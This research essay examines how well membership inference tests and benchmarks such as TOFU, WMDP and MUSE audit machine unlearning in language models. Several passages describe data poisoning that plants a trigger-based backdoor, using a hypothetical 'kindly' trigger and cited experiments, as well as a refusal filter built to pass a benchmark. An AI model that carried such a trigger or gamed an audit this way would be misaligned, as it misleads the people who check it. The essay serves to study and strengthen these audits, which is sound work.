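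Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested existing attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. In most settings the attacks barely beat guessing. One reason is that the models make few passes over a very large dataset, which leaves little of the example-specific improvement that a membership test needs. The other is that the text of members and non-members can overlap. For example, a news story missing from the training data may share whole paragraphs with another newspaper's version that was included. The attacks were also very sensitive to small changes in a text.

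An AUC of 0.5 after unlearning is evidence of forgetting only if the same test could detect the examples in the original model. If a developer unlearns a document from the pretraining data, the AUC may well have been about 0.5 beforehand. The news task in MUSE meets the condition, since the test separated training examples from unseen ones almost perfectly before unlearning.

Duan and colleagues' finding applies to the attacks that existed in early 2024. Researchers have kept looking for better ones, for instance in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) and *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025). The most thorough tests are still hard to use because they require so much computation, and Naderloui and colleagues warn that per-example attacks may be impractical for production-scale language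 models.

### Choosing the unseen examples

A strong attack can still mislead if the unseen examples differ from the forget set for reasons unrelated to deletion. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, checked for this problem using models for which they knew the right answer. They fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 passages, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point without 200 of them. A sound test should give the second version of each model an AUC near 0.5, since it was not fine-tuned on those 200 passages. They scored each passage by dividing the model's loss on it by the loss before any fine-tuning, which adjusts for some passages being harder than others.

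The passages came from two public benchmarks, ArxivMIA (abstracts of scientific papers) and BookMIA (book excerpts). Both label each text as a likely member or likely non-member of the original model's pretraining data. Gulati and Wunder took the fine-tuning passages from the likely members and used 300 likely non-members as the unseen group. The retrained models had AUCs of 0.474 and 0.473 on ArxivMIA, but 0.122 (Llama) and 0.257 (Qwen) on BookMIA. An auditor relying on BookMIA would have concluded that the retrained models had failed to forget the 200 passages, even though they had never been fine-tuned on them.

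The likely cause is that BookMIA's two labels correspond to different sets of books. Fine-tuning on the 800 retained passages presumably also changed the model's predictions for other passages from the same pool. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the unseen group with unused passages from the pool that supplied the forget set, the AUC for Qwen moved from 0.257 to 0.523. They ran this check only on Qwen and only after seeing the original failure, so they claim a mismatch in that one case. Testing the original models would not have exposed the problem, because their AUC on BookMIA was about 0.46, close to chance, before fine-tuning. A mismatch can also hide a failed deletion if the unseen texts score like training texts for some other reason.

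They then judged three unlearning methods on ArxivMIA with Llama, where the retrained reference had passed. The methods were gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, NPO combined with the same training, and SCRUB. A method had to bring the AUC between 0.45 and 0.55. It also could not raise perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by more than 10% on either the retained passages or a separate test set. Finally, the unlearning had to be targeted. For any set of passages P, they measured

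$$\mathrm{TSF}(P) = \frac{L_{\text{unlearned}}(P) - L_{\text{fine-tuned}}(P)}{L_{\text{retrained}}(F) - L_{\text{fine-tuned}}(F)}$$

where L is the average loss and F is the forget set. The denominator is the change in loss on the forget set that retraining would produce. A method had to achieve at least half of that change on the forget set and no more than a fifth of it, in either direction, on the retained passages. Suppose retraining raises the forget-set loss from 2.0 to 2.5. A method that raises it to 2.3 scores 0.6 and passes this part, but if it also raises the loss on retained passages by 0.15, it scores 0.3 there and fails.

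Exact retraining passed every criterion in all three runs, but no tested setting of the three methods passed them all in any run. Four settings of gradient ascent had an average AUC in the accepted range, but the AUC was near chance because they had ruined the model, multiplying its perplexity on the retained passages by between about 13 and 49 million. On BookMIA with the corrected comparison group, an aggressive form of gradient ascent had an AUC of 0.501, closer to the chance level of 0.5 than retraining's 0.523, even though the model had collapsed in two of three runs.

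Routine further training can also look a little like forgetting. When Gulati and Wunder trained the ArxivMIA models on 200 new records, without deleting anything, the forget-set loss moved 13% of the way to its value in the retrained models.

These failures do not rule out the three methods in general, because the experiments covered only two small models, a fine-tuning technique that trains a small set of added weights, and a limited range of settings. The membership score was also simple and applied the same rule to every passage. Even if a method had passed, a stronger attack could still have found traces of the examples.

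Even if the model had passed the test, someone who kept the earlier version could still have detected the deletion. Gulati and Wunder compared each passage's loss before and after exact retraining, and could rank deleted passages above retained ones with an AUC above 0.99. Comparing the two models can therefore reveal that someone asked for a record's removal, even when the released model is free of that record's influence.

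For pretraining data, developers can rarely check the comparison group this way, because they would have to retrain the whole model without the forget set. Outside auditors often do not know what the training data contained.

### Neither member nor non-member

An ordinary membership test is trained to separate members from non-members, but the auditor applies it to unlearned examples, which may resemble neither. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, argue that this makes such audits overestimate forgetting even when the test is well trained. They reason that training lowers the loss on members and unlearning raises it on the forget set, while neither process uses non-members. The unlearned examples' features, the numbers the network computes internally from them, may therefore differ from those of both members and non-members. The test can still only classify each example as one or the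 other, and the auditor counts those classified as non-members as forgotten.

Sun and colleagues support this with a bound on the test's error rate for forgotten examples. Besides the usual terms for training error and limited data, the bound contains

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_\infty(\mathcal{F}_t \,\|\, \mathcal{F}_u)}$$

where F_t is the distribution of features on which the test trained, F_u is the distribution for the forgotten examples, and D_∞ is the logarithm of the largest ratio between their densities. They conclude that the bias is unavoidable, but the bound does not establish this. It is an upper limit, so it states how large the error could be without showing that any error occurs. It is also loose. If some feature value is four times as common in the test's training data as among the forgotten examples, the extra term is already 0.83, for an error rate that cannot exceed 1.

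The argument about opposing updates applies well to gradient ascent, but not to retraining or to fine-tuning on the retain set alone, because those procedures make no updates from the forget set. The argument still gives good reason to distrust tests built without any unlearned examples. U-LiRA and RULI avoid that problem by design, but Sun and colleagues object that such tests still leave some mismatch and require dozens of extra models.

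Their alternative, Statistical Membership Inference (SMI), drops the classification of individual examples. It treats the forgotten examples' features as a mixture of the other two groups:

$$\mathcal{F}_u \approx (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{F}_m + \rho\,\mathcal{F}_n$$

Here F_m and F_n are the feature distributions of members and non-members, and ρ is the share of the forgotten group that looks like non-members. The basic version finds the ρ that best reproduces the spread and correlations of the forgotten examples' features. A second version, SMI-M, first transforms the features with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and then matches averages. If μ stands for a group's average after this step, the best value is

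$$\rho = \frac{\langle \mu_u - \mu_m,\; \mu_n - \mu_m\rangle}{\lVert \mu_n - \mu_m\rVert^2}$$

with anything below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearest limit. With a single untransformed feature that averages 10 for members, 4 for non-members and 5.5 for forgotten examples, ρ is 4.5/6, or 0.75.

The mixture assumption is hard to reconcile with the argument that led to it, because forgotten examples that occupy a region of their own are not a blend of members and non-members. In the earlier example, gradient ascent drives the log-odds of 47 + 38 = 85 down to −4, while models that trained on the sum average 3.0 and models that did not average 1.5. With log-odds as the only feature, the formula gives 7/1.5, or about 4.7, which the cap reduces to 1. SMI would indicate complete forgetting, although the unnaturally low confidence reveals the deletion. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption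 does not always hold. When they faked unlearning with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead the network, the estimate was far above 10. They suggest treating such values as a warning, but an auditor would see them only before applying the cap.

Sun and colleagues tested SMI only on image classifiers. For fully retrained networks, where the right answer is 100%, SMI-M gave estimates between 90% and 94% in the main comparisons, while LiRA classified between 84% and 90% of the forgotten pictures as non-members. SMI-M was also much faster, taking about four seconds on CIFAR-100, whereas training a single shadow model took about 41 minutes. But its estimates depend on the kernel's width. At a quarter of the recommended width, the estimate for a retrained CIFAR-100 network fell from 90% to 24%. Sun and colleagues could tell that 24% was wrong because they knew the network had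 been retrained. An auditor of an approximate method would have no known right answer to compare the estimate with.

For SCRUB, SMI-M's estimates ranged from 62% to 78%, with no independent measure of the true value. Taken literally, an estimate of 75% means that a quarter of the forgotten pictures still look like members, but it does not show which ones. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method is weaker than a membership test on any single example, and they recommend at least 20 examples per class. The method is therefore poorly suited to a deletion request from one person, who needs to know about their own record.

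## Why can a model pass a membership test and keep the skill?

After successful unlearning, a model should treat the forgotten examples as it treats examples it has never seen. But a model that has a skill also succeeds on examples it has never seen. If the company deletes its 1,000 additions and the model can still add, it should get the deleted sums right about as often as sums it has never seen, and a membership test should find no difference between them.

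The addition example makes this exact. Suppose an auditor gives the model the 1,000 forgotten sums and 1,000 unseen ones, and scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let a be the share of forgotten sums the model gets right and b the share of unseen sums. A random forgotten sum outscores a random unseen one with probability a(1−b), and the two tie with probability ab + (1−a)(1−b). A tie counts as half a win, so

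$$\mathrm{AUC} = a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

A model that can add and gets 97% of both groups right has the same AUC, 0.5, as a model that can't add and gets 2% of both groups right. This is because the AUC depends only on the difference between a and b. The auditor could tell the two models apart by looking at b, the accuracy on unseen sums.

Most membership tests use the loss, which is a finer score than accuracy. Two groups with the same accuracy can therefore have an AUC above 0.5, for instance if the model is slightly more confident about the forgotten sums. But the AUC is still 0.5 whenever the losses in the two groups have the same distribution, whether they are all close to 0.03 (97% confidence in the right answer) or all close to 3.9 (2% confidence).

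### Membership advantage and the generalization gap

Yeom and colleagues proved a general version of this point in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. They measure an attack by its advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, and analyse a simple attack on a model whose loss never exceeds some constant B. The attacker computes the loss ℓ on an example and answers "non-member" with probability ℓ/B. On unseen examples, the attacker therefore gives this answer at a rate equal to the average unseen loss divided by B, and on training examples at a rate equal to the average training loss divided by B. The advantage is the difference between the two rates:

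$$\mathrm{Adv} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{unseen}}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{training}}[\ell]}{B}$$

The numerator is the generalization gap. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, then B is 1 and the advantage equals the gap in accuracy. The attacker's advantage is therefore 0.02 against a model that gets 99% of its training sums and 97% of unseen sums right, and also 0.02 against a model that gets 4% and 2% right. The derivation also works with forgotten examples in place of training examples.

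A second theorem in the same paper shows that if the training algorithm satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε, no attack of any kind can have an advantage above e^ε − 1, which is about 0.105 for ε = 0.1. Yeom and colleagues cite a training algorithm by Wu and colleagues that has such a guarantee for strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped ones with a minimum amount of curvature) and provably produces models that perform close to the best possible. So some simple kinds of model can provably learn a task well while revealing little about which examples they trained on. Developers of any useful model also aim for good generalization.

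The first theorem concerns only one attack, and other attacks can succeed without any average overfitting. Yeom and colleagues demonstrate this with a training algorithm altered to leak membership. For each training example, the algorithm uses secret keys to generate a few extra inputs with labels, all of which look random, and adds them to the training data. An attacker who knows the keys can regenerate the extra inputs for any candidate example and check whether the model returns the matching labels. With 16 possible labels and three keys, an example from outside the training data would pass this check by chance about once in 4,096 times. The altered algorithm generalizes almost as well as the original. When the team used it to train image networks, the attacker could recover membership and the networks lost very little accuracy.

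Leaks also arise without sabotage. Carlini and colleagues found with LiRA that a model with a small average gap can still memorise a few unusual examples, so a near-zero gap is not enough to establish privacy. A stronger attack that finds such leaks is better at detecting what the model has stored about individual examples, but it reveals no more about how well the model adds than the simple attack does.

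### Complete unlearning as reliance on generalization

One definition of successful unlearning explicitly allows the model to keep using the skill. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives each example a membership score from 1, where the model's response still fully reflects having trained on the example, to 0, where the response relies purely on generalization and the example counts as completely unlearned. In the earlier LiRA example, the company's model gave "85" a probability of 94% after "47 + 38 =", while models that had trained on other additions gave it about 82%. If that 82% reflects generalization alone, a model that has completely unlearned the sum should still answer it correctly, with a confidence of about 82%.

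Wang and colleagues estimate the membership score with a method called Interpolated Approximate Measurement. It places the original model's response to the example at the fitted end of a scale, and the response of at least one shadow model that never trained on the example at the generalized end. It then interpolates between them and fits a distribution of likely responses at each level. For each distribution, it calculates the probability of a response lower than the unlearned model's, and it takes a weighted average of these probabilities as the score. The method needs only one shadow model, so it takes much less compute than LiRA, and the team also applies it to language models. An example's score depends on how far the unlearned model has moved from the fitted end towards the generalized end. If the model generalizes well, the response at the generalized end is also confident and correct.

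Cruder membership tests do respond to skill. Wang and colleagues warn that attacks whose shadow models have never trained on the example tend to misclassify unseen examples as members when the model generalizes to them easily. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that unlearning was incomplete, when the model was simply good at the task. More thorough attacks avoid this error by also training shadow models on the example. This makes them less sensitive to skill, so they are better tests of membership but even less useful as tests of ability.

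### When other data teach the same thing

Exact deletion can leave a skill in place because the retained data teach it too. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) ran the retraining experiment that is usually too expensive. They trained language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of educational web text. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. Depending on its size, a model did this for about 77,000 to 176,000 of these 50-token passages. The team deleted those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch.

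When the team deleted only exact copies, the retrained models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word. With a stricter filter that removed any stretch of text sharing five consecutive tokens with one of the passages, the models could still complete about 1%. These fractions were fairly stable across model sizes.

The passages survived for two main reasons. For every one that Liu and colleagues searched for in the original data, they found near-duplicates that the filter had missed. Deleting "47 + 38 = 85" would similarly leave "38 + 47 = 85" and "47 plus 38 is 85". As the filters became stricter, the surviving passages shifted from text such as famous quotations to patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals. Two checks supported this shift. The team tested whether models trained on different data could complete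 the same passages, and used another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to identify which were simple patterns.

Most of this evidence concerns text completion, and Liu and colleagues found no sign of what they call creative generalization. The 40% figure mostly reflects the difficulty of finding every copy of a text, so it does not measure the share of skills that survive deletion. Counting in Roman numerals is a small skill, but it survives as the addition argument predicts. The model retrained without the exact passage can still produce it by continuing the pattern.

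In a second experiment, by Liu and colleagues, models learned a text without ever seeing an intact copy. The researchers took passages of about 1,000 characters, such as an excerpt from a recent news article, and made 2,000 corrupted copies of each. In one version, they replaced every second token with a random one, so that no two consecutive tokens of the original survived. After fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the original word for word. Other corruptions worked less well, and cutting the text into short chunks mostly failed. Because the copies were designed for this purpose, the experiment shows that such learning is possible, but not how often it happens with ordinary training data. A search for matching text can therefore correctly report that a passage is absent from the training data even though the model learned the passage from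 that data.

A translation experiment gives clearer evidence about a skill. In *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a multilingual model to translate Czech and Lithuanian into English, then tried to make it forget how to translate from Lithuanian. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

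| Model | Czech to English | Lithuanian to English |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on both languages | 27.63 | 17.54 |
| Fine-tuned on Czech only (the retrained reference) | 26.19 | 12.31 |
| After unlearning Lithuanian with LOFT, the team's own method | 22.88 | 13.04 |

The reference had no Lithuanian examples in its fine-tuning, yet it still scored 12.31, presumably because the original model could already translate from Lithuanian. Fang and colleagues describe LOFT's score of 13.04 as successful forgetting of the translation capability, because it is so close to the reference. By the standard for removing the fine-tuning data, this is a good result on Lithuanian. As evidence that the model has lost the capability it is weak, since the model kept about three-quarters of its earlier BLEU score. (BLEU isn't a direct measure of how much of a language a model knows, so the fraction is only a rough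 guide.)

### Skills that come from the forget set

If the remaining training data also teach the skill, the developer can argue that the retrained reference model would have it too. That defence fails for what Yoon and colleagues call derived capabilities, which come from training on the forget set and extend beyond its examples. They list reasoning skills, habits of style and of using software tools, and behaviours planted by a few malicious examples.

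In their main hypothetical example, a developer trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions generated by another company's frontier model, and the developer's model gets better at mathematics. Several AI companies forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs, so the other company might demand that the developer remove the influence of this data. Yoon and colleagues point out that the model could refuse to answer the questions from the dataset, and so appear to have unlearned them, while remaining just as good at other mathematics.

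The same thing can happen with a membership test, even if the model gives no refusals. Suppose the company's 1,000 additions came from such a source and raised the model's accuracy on unseen sums from 40% to 97%. A model retrained without them would get 40% of both the forgotten and the unseen sums right, for an AUC of 0.5. If an unlearning method removes the stored answers but leaves the improved ability to add, the model gets 97% of both groups right, and its AUC is also 0.5. PrivLeak, which compares the two AUCs, would be 0, the best possible score, although the model has kept the entire improvement of 57 percentage points that it gained from the data the company was supposed to remove.

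Some unlearning methods are designed to leave a model in this state. If the model gets 97% of unseen sums right, the rewinding step that Kurmanji and colleagues added to SCRUB is meant to bring its accuracy on the forgotten sums to 97% as well. This is a sensible way to hide which sums were in the training data, but the target is based on the model's current ability to add, which may have come from the forgotten data.

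Data poisoning gives experimental evidence that derived behaviour can survive unlearning. An attacker who poisons a dataset adds examples that teach a model something its developer doesn't want. For instance, the attacker might add 100 sums containing the word "kindly", with answers that are one too high. The model may then learn to add one to the answer whenever it sees "kindly", including in sums the attacker never wrote. This rule is a very pure example of a derived capability, because no other data teach it, so a model retrained without the 100 sums would not follow it.

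Yoon and colleagues cite experiments on such cases, published by Pawelczyk and colleagues in 2025. The forget set consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and the researchers measured whether unlearning reduced the effect of the poison. Existing methods often failed to remove it, across several attack types and model architectures. The summary by Yoon and colleagues covers only the surviving behaviour, so it doesn't establish that the same models would have passed a membership test. It does show that running an unlearning algorithm on every poisoned example may not remove what the model learned from them. To find out whether that learning is gone, an auditor has to try the trigger on new inputs, which a membership test on the 100 poisoned sums doesn't do.

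### If the model really matched the retrained reference

Supporters of membership tests can reasonably reply that when the forget set was the only source of a skill, faithful deletion removes the skill too. In that case, showing that the data's influence is gone also shows that the skill is gone. Yoon and colleagues accept this implication and call it "uncomfortable", because forget sets are often entangled with abilities that developers want to keep. In their view, a method designed to keep a skill that came from the forget set may be useful, but it isn't unlearning.

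The implication holds if the unlearned model matches the retrained reference, but a test on forget-set examples alone can't establish that match. This is easiest to see with the AUC, because a model that can add and a reference that can't may both score 0.5.

A per-example test such as U-LiRA can still miss a surviving skill. As defined, it compares the model with others that never trained on the sum being tested but may have trained on many other additions. If those additions taught the comparison models to add, they also get 47 + 38 right, and the surviving skill looks normal. An auditor can correct this by leaving all 1,000 additions out of the comparison models' training data. If nothing else taught them addition, these models would get only about 2% of the forgotten sums right, and the company's model would stand out. TOFU's forget quality already makes this kind of comparison. So when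 the forget set was the only source of a skill, a well-designed test on the forgotten examples can detect that the skill has survived.

A model can pass even this improved test and still have the skill. The company could train the model to fail only on the 1,000 forgotten sums. The model would then get 2% of them right, like the reference, and still answer 46 + 39 correctly. An auditor could detect this by comparing the forgotten sums with unseen ones, since the AUC would be 0.5 + (0.02 − 0.97)/2, or 0.025.

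The two comparisons together are much stronger than either alone. If the model does as badly as the reference on forgotten sums, and no better on unseen sums than on forgotten ones, it must do badly on unseen sums too. But this conclusion depends on the model's results on unseen sums, and an auditor who has those can check how many are right.

The earliest measure of complete unlearning took this direct approach. According to Wang and colleagues, Cao and his co-author ran the unlearned and retrained models on a representative set of examples and counted how often their predictions matched. Wang and colleagues object that this measure can't isolate the influence of any individual training example. That is a serious weakness when someone asks for a record to be deleted, but it matters much less when testing whether a skill is gone. The comparison still covers only the tasks in the test set,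 so an unlearned model might match the retrained one on written sums but not on story problems or other rewordings.

### Losing the skill and failing the test

The opposite error can also occur, when a model has lost a skill but a membership test still gives a score far from chance. Fang and colleagues report an example in image recognition. They trained a network on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, and then retrained it from scratch without four of the classes. The original network correctly named 99.8% of the training pictures and 74.8% of the test pictures from those four classes. The retrained network named none of these pictures correctly, so it had lost the skill, and it had never trained on any of them.

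Fang and colleagues then used LiRA to compare the training pictures from the four classes with the test pictures from the same classes. The AUC was close to 0 for the retrained network, almost as far as possible from the chance level of 0.5, and close to 0.5 for LOFT. An auditor who required a score near chance would have accepted LOFT, an approximate method, and rejected exact retraining. A simpler membership test in the same paper gave a very different result. It flagged about 97% of the forgotten training pictures as members in the original network and none in the retrained one.

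Fang and colleagues suggest that the retrained network was much less confident about the forgotten training pictures than about the non-members, potentially because it had lost the classes completely. This is hard to reconcile with their comparison, since the non-members were test pictures from the same missing classes. The near-zero AUC more likely comes from the way LiRA uses its shadow models. The 16 shadow models were trained on all 200 classes, using the training pictures but not the test pictures, so they were probably very confident about the training pictures and less consistent about the test pictures. The retrained network had almost no confidence in the right label for either set. That is further from the shadow models' usual behaviour on training pictures than on test pictures, so LiRA would give the training pictures lower scores. If this explanation is right, the near-zero AUC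 does not reflect any trace of the pictures in the retrained network.

In other cases, the unlearning itself leaves a real trace. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker could find out what a model's developers had made it forget, even when the model no longer gave the answer. The attacker here wants to know whether an example was in the forget set, not whether it was in the training data. Across 258 unlearned models, the attacks identified examples from the forget set with up to 99% accuracy.

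An earlier draft by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, *FUMA*, gives details of the main experiment. The team took Llama-2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and made each copy unlearn a single question and answer, either about a fictitious author from TOFU or about a real public figure from RWKU. The attacker received five questions and had to pick the one that the model had unlearned, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. These are the results when all five questions concerned the same topic:

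| Attack | Needs the model's weights? | Correct first guess |
|---|---|---|
| Highest loss on the question | No | 14.8% |
| Loss over several sampled answers | No | 20.7% |
| GPT-4 reads the model's answers | No | 22.5% |
| Largest gradient | Yes | 34.6% |
| Gradient in the added weights relative to the rest | Yes | 99.0% |

The gradient measures how strongly the loss on a question would respond to small changes in the weights. The unlearning procedure had pushed up the loss on one question over 600 passes, which left an unusually large gradient on that question. The team had made the changes in a small set of added weights, so the best attack also compared the gradient in those weights with the gradient in the rest of the model. It would presumably have to be modified somewhat if the developer had merged the added weights into the original ones. In a harder version of the task, the attacker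 had to find the unlearned question among 2,878 possibilities, and the method still ranked it first for 27 of 30 models.

These models had lost the ability to give one particular answer, which is much narrower than losing a skill. Still, the experiment shows that removing an answer can leave evidence that is easy to find. Whether the models "pass" also depends on what the auditor can inspect, because their gradients revealed the removal, but they looked almost normal under every attack that used only outputs. *Imprint of the Forgotten* describes a similar problem in graph neural networks, which learn from data such as social connections. It reports that membership tests based on overfitting are ineffective at identifying unlearned data, although unlearning can leave an imprint that other attacks exploit.

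A model can also fail the test after losing a skill if it still remembers training examples. It might no longer be able to add but still recite many memorised answers, so that it correctly answers 60% of the sums it was meant to forget and only 2% of unseen ones. The table compares this case with the others from the addition example, with each AUC calculated from right and wrong answers as at the start of the section.

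| | Passes the membership test | Fails the membership test |
|---|---|---|
| **Can still add** | 97% of forgotten and 97% of unseen sums right; AUC 0.50. The stored answers are gone, but the general skill remains. | 2% of forgotten and 97% of unseen sums right; AUC 0.025. The company has suppressed only the 1,000 answers. |
| **Can no longer add** | 2% of forgotten and 2% of unseen sums right; AUC 0.50. Nothing else taught addition, and the model matches the retrained reference. | 60% of forgotten and 2% of unseen sums right; AUC 0.79. The general skill is gone, but many memorised answers remain. |

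## What happens when an audit reuses the prompts from unlearning?

If a model fails only on the 1,000 sums it was trained to forget, an auditor can discover this by testing it on a few unseen sums, but many audits include no unseen prompts. The auditor, often the team that did the unlearning, runs the forget-set prompts through the finished model and reports how few it answers correctly. Because unlearning trained the model to fail on exactly those prompts, the result overstates how much the model has forgotten.

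In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024), Thaker, Hu and colleagues reviewed 72 unlearning papers from that year and found that 82% measured success with one fixed set of forget prompts and another of retain prompts. Five benchmarks, including TOFU and WMDP, accounted for almost half of the papers. Researchers can use a fixed test set without unlearning on its prompts, but TOFU tests models on the questions they were trained to forget, along with variations on them. Thaker and colleagues also found papers that reported results on the prompts used for training even though a separate test set was available.

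### How a model learns to fail on a list

Most unlearning methods minimise an objective that Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, write in this general form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lambda_F\,\mathcal{L}_F(\theta; F) + \lambda_R\,\mathcal{L}_R(\theta; R)$$

θ denotes the model's weights. The first term shrinks as the model moves away from the forget-set answers, the second shrinks as the model better preserves its behaviour on the retain set, and the λs set the relative weight of the two terms.

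Both terms of the unlearning objective are computed from a finite list of examples. In the addition case, the first term depends only on the model's answers to the 1,000 prompts, so its value is the same whether the model has lost the ability to add or still adds correctly on every other prompt. The second term may even favour the model that can still add, because a model that can't will do worse on any retained text that contains sums. Unlearning usually also worsens some answers to similar prompts, but the objective doesn't determine how far this effect extends.

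The generalization gap of forgetting measures the difference:

$$G = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{held-out prompts for the same target}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{prompts used in unlearning})$$

Suppose an auditor writes new prompts that test addition and gets these results:

| | Prompts used in unlearning | Held-out prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 97% | 91% | −6 points |
| After unlearning | 3% | 61% | 58 points |

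An audit that reused the prompts from unlearning would show a 94-point drop in accuracy, while accuracy on the held-out prompts fell by 30 points. The model was already slightly less accurate on the held-out prompts before unlearning, so the effect of unlearning on the gap is the difference between the two drops, 64 points.

A small gap doesn't establish that unlearning succeeded, because a method that changes nothing also leaves the gap where it was. The auditor so needs to report the held-out accuracy itself, which is 61% here. Reporting the gap as well gives an estimate of how misleading the reused prompts would have been.

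If the held-out prompts are unseen sums, G equals b − a in the earlier AUC formula. A membership test that compares forgotten sums with unseen ones would therefore also reveal this gap, with an AUC of 0.21.

A system can pass such an audit without any change to the model. Thaker and colleagues built a filter that searches each TOFU question and answer for the name of an author in the forget set and substitutes a refusal when it finds one. The filter refused every forget-set question in the 1% and 5% tasks and 99.7% of them in the 10% task, while the system still answered every retained question correctly. The system would still fail TOFU's comparison with a retrained model.

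The same team found a less obvious case in embedding-corrupted prompts (ECO), a method that trains a classifier to recognise forget-set prompts and scrambles the model's input when it finds one. For WMDP, ECO's developers had trained the classifier on the benchmark's questions instead of the documents supplied for unlearning. The testing software began each question with a standard line naming its topic. The topic names generally included the word "college" for retained questions but not for hazardous ones, and the classifier was relying on that word. When Thaker and colleagues removed the opening line, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing.

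Training on benchmark questions doesn't always inflate the score this much. Thaker and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on WMDP questions, and report that it lowered biosecurity accuracy to 32.8% on the full set of questions and 31.7% in a held-out version of the test. But when they trained it on the WMDP documents instead, what it learned did not carry over to multiple-choice questions, and it recognised the hazardous ones no better than chance.

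### How far to move from the training prompts

A held-out prompt can differ from the training prompts in several ways, and the gap may depend heavily on which kind the auditor chooses.

| Change | Example for 47 + 38 = 85 | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The same question, reworded | "What do you get if you add 38 to 47?" | The model has learned to fail on particular wordings. |
| The same fact in another task or format | "Which of these equals 47 + 38: 75, 85 or 95?" | The model can still use the fact when the task looks different. |
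| Different content that needs the same knowledge or skill | 46 + 39, or the total on a receipt | The model has lost some examples but can still add. |

A developer who wants to remove one fact mainly needs the model to fail on rewordings and in other formats. That isn't enough for a skill, because even 50 rewordings of each of the 1,000 additions would test only 1,000 sums.

### The same question in other words

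Singh and colleagues count a fact as forgotten only if the model gets every version of the question wrong. For each question in RWKU, the benchmark about famous people, they had three small language models write three paraphrases each. They also tested the questions after three unrelated retained questions with their answers, which encourages a model to keep answering. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each answer was correct.

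Measured accuracy on the forgotten facts was 6% to 28% higher with this method than with asking each question once, depending on the unlearning method. A single-question audit had therefore overstated how much the models had forgotten.

Some of the increase is unrelated to unlearning. The original model's accuracy also rose, by 17%, because a model with several attempts is more likely to get one right. With ten independent attempts and a 10% chance of success on each, it would get at least one right with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Attempts at the same fact are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but an auditor should still run the original model on the same paraphrases for comparison. The RWKU models had unlearned from passages about the celebrities, not from the test questions, so their results show the danger of testing a single wording, which is a broader problem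 than reusing training prompts.

Singh and colleagues' own dataset, Less Prominent Facts, is closer to an audit that reuses prompts, because unlearning trains on the questions themselves. It has 100 forget-set questions about five events, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. With 15 paraphrases of each question, accuracy rose by 31% for the original model and by up to 43% for unlearned ones. A model is unlikely to guess the answers, which are names, places and dates. By contrast, TOFU contains many yes/no questions, and a model that guessed independently on ten versions of the same yes/no question would almost certainly get at least one right.

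An audit can also miss retained knowledge if it checks only for the original wording of an answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, used NPO to make a small Llama model forget TOFU authors. One question asked which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, and the original answer said that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning, the model still answered "She mainly writes in English," even though its probability for the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order, had fallen from 1.00 to 0.20.

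Li, Wang and colleagues attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect. A model's probabilities for all possible answers must add up to 1, so when unlearning makes one answer less likely, others must become more likely. Suppose a model gives "85" a probability of 0.90 and "eighty-five" a probability of 0.06, with the remaining 0.04 spread over wrong answers. If unlearning cuts "85" to 0.05 and leaves the other answers in the same proportions, "eighty-five" rises to 0.06/0.10 × 0.95, or 0.57. An auditor who searches only for the characters "85" would conclude that the model can no longer do the sum. To keep the probability from moving to a paraphrase, the researchers also train against the model's most probable answers.

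### The same knowledge in another format

Unlearning in one format may not carry over to another. Thaker and colleagues cite work by Lynch and colleagues on a model whose developers had used sentence completion to make it forget Harry Potter. The model still accurately answered multiple-choice questions about the books.

In their own experiments, they mostly found the reverse problem, in which small changes to a prompt made unlearned models fail on knowledge they were supposed to keep. One experiment replaced a wrong option in each multiple-choice question from MMLU, a general knowledge test, with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the WMDP documents. Accuracy dropped by 12% for the original Zephyr-7B model and by 27% after RMU, which left the unlearned model close to guessing. On college biology, the drops were 2% and 20%. RMU had apparently made the model fail when certain terms appeared, whether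 or not the question required hazardous knowledge.

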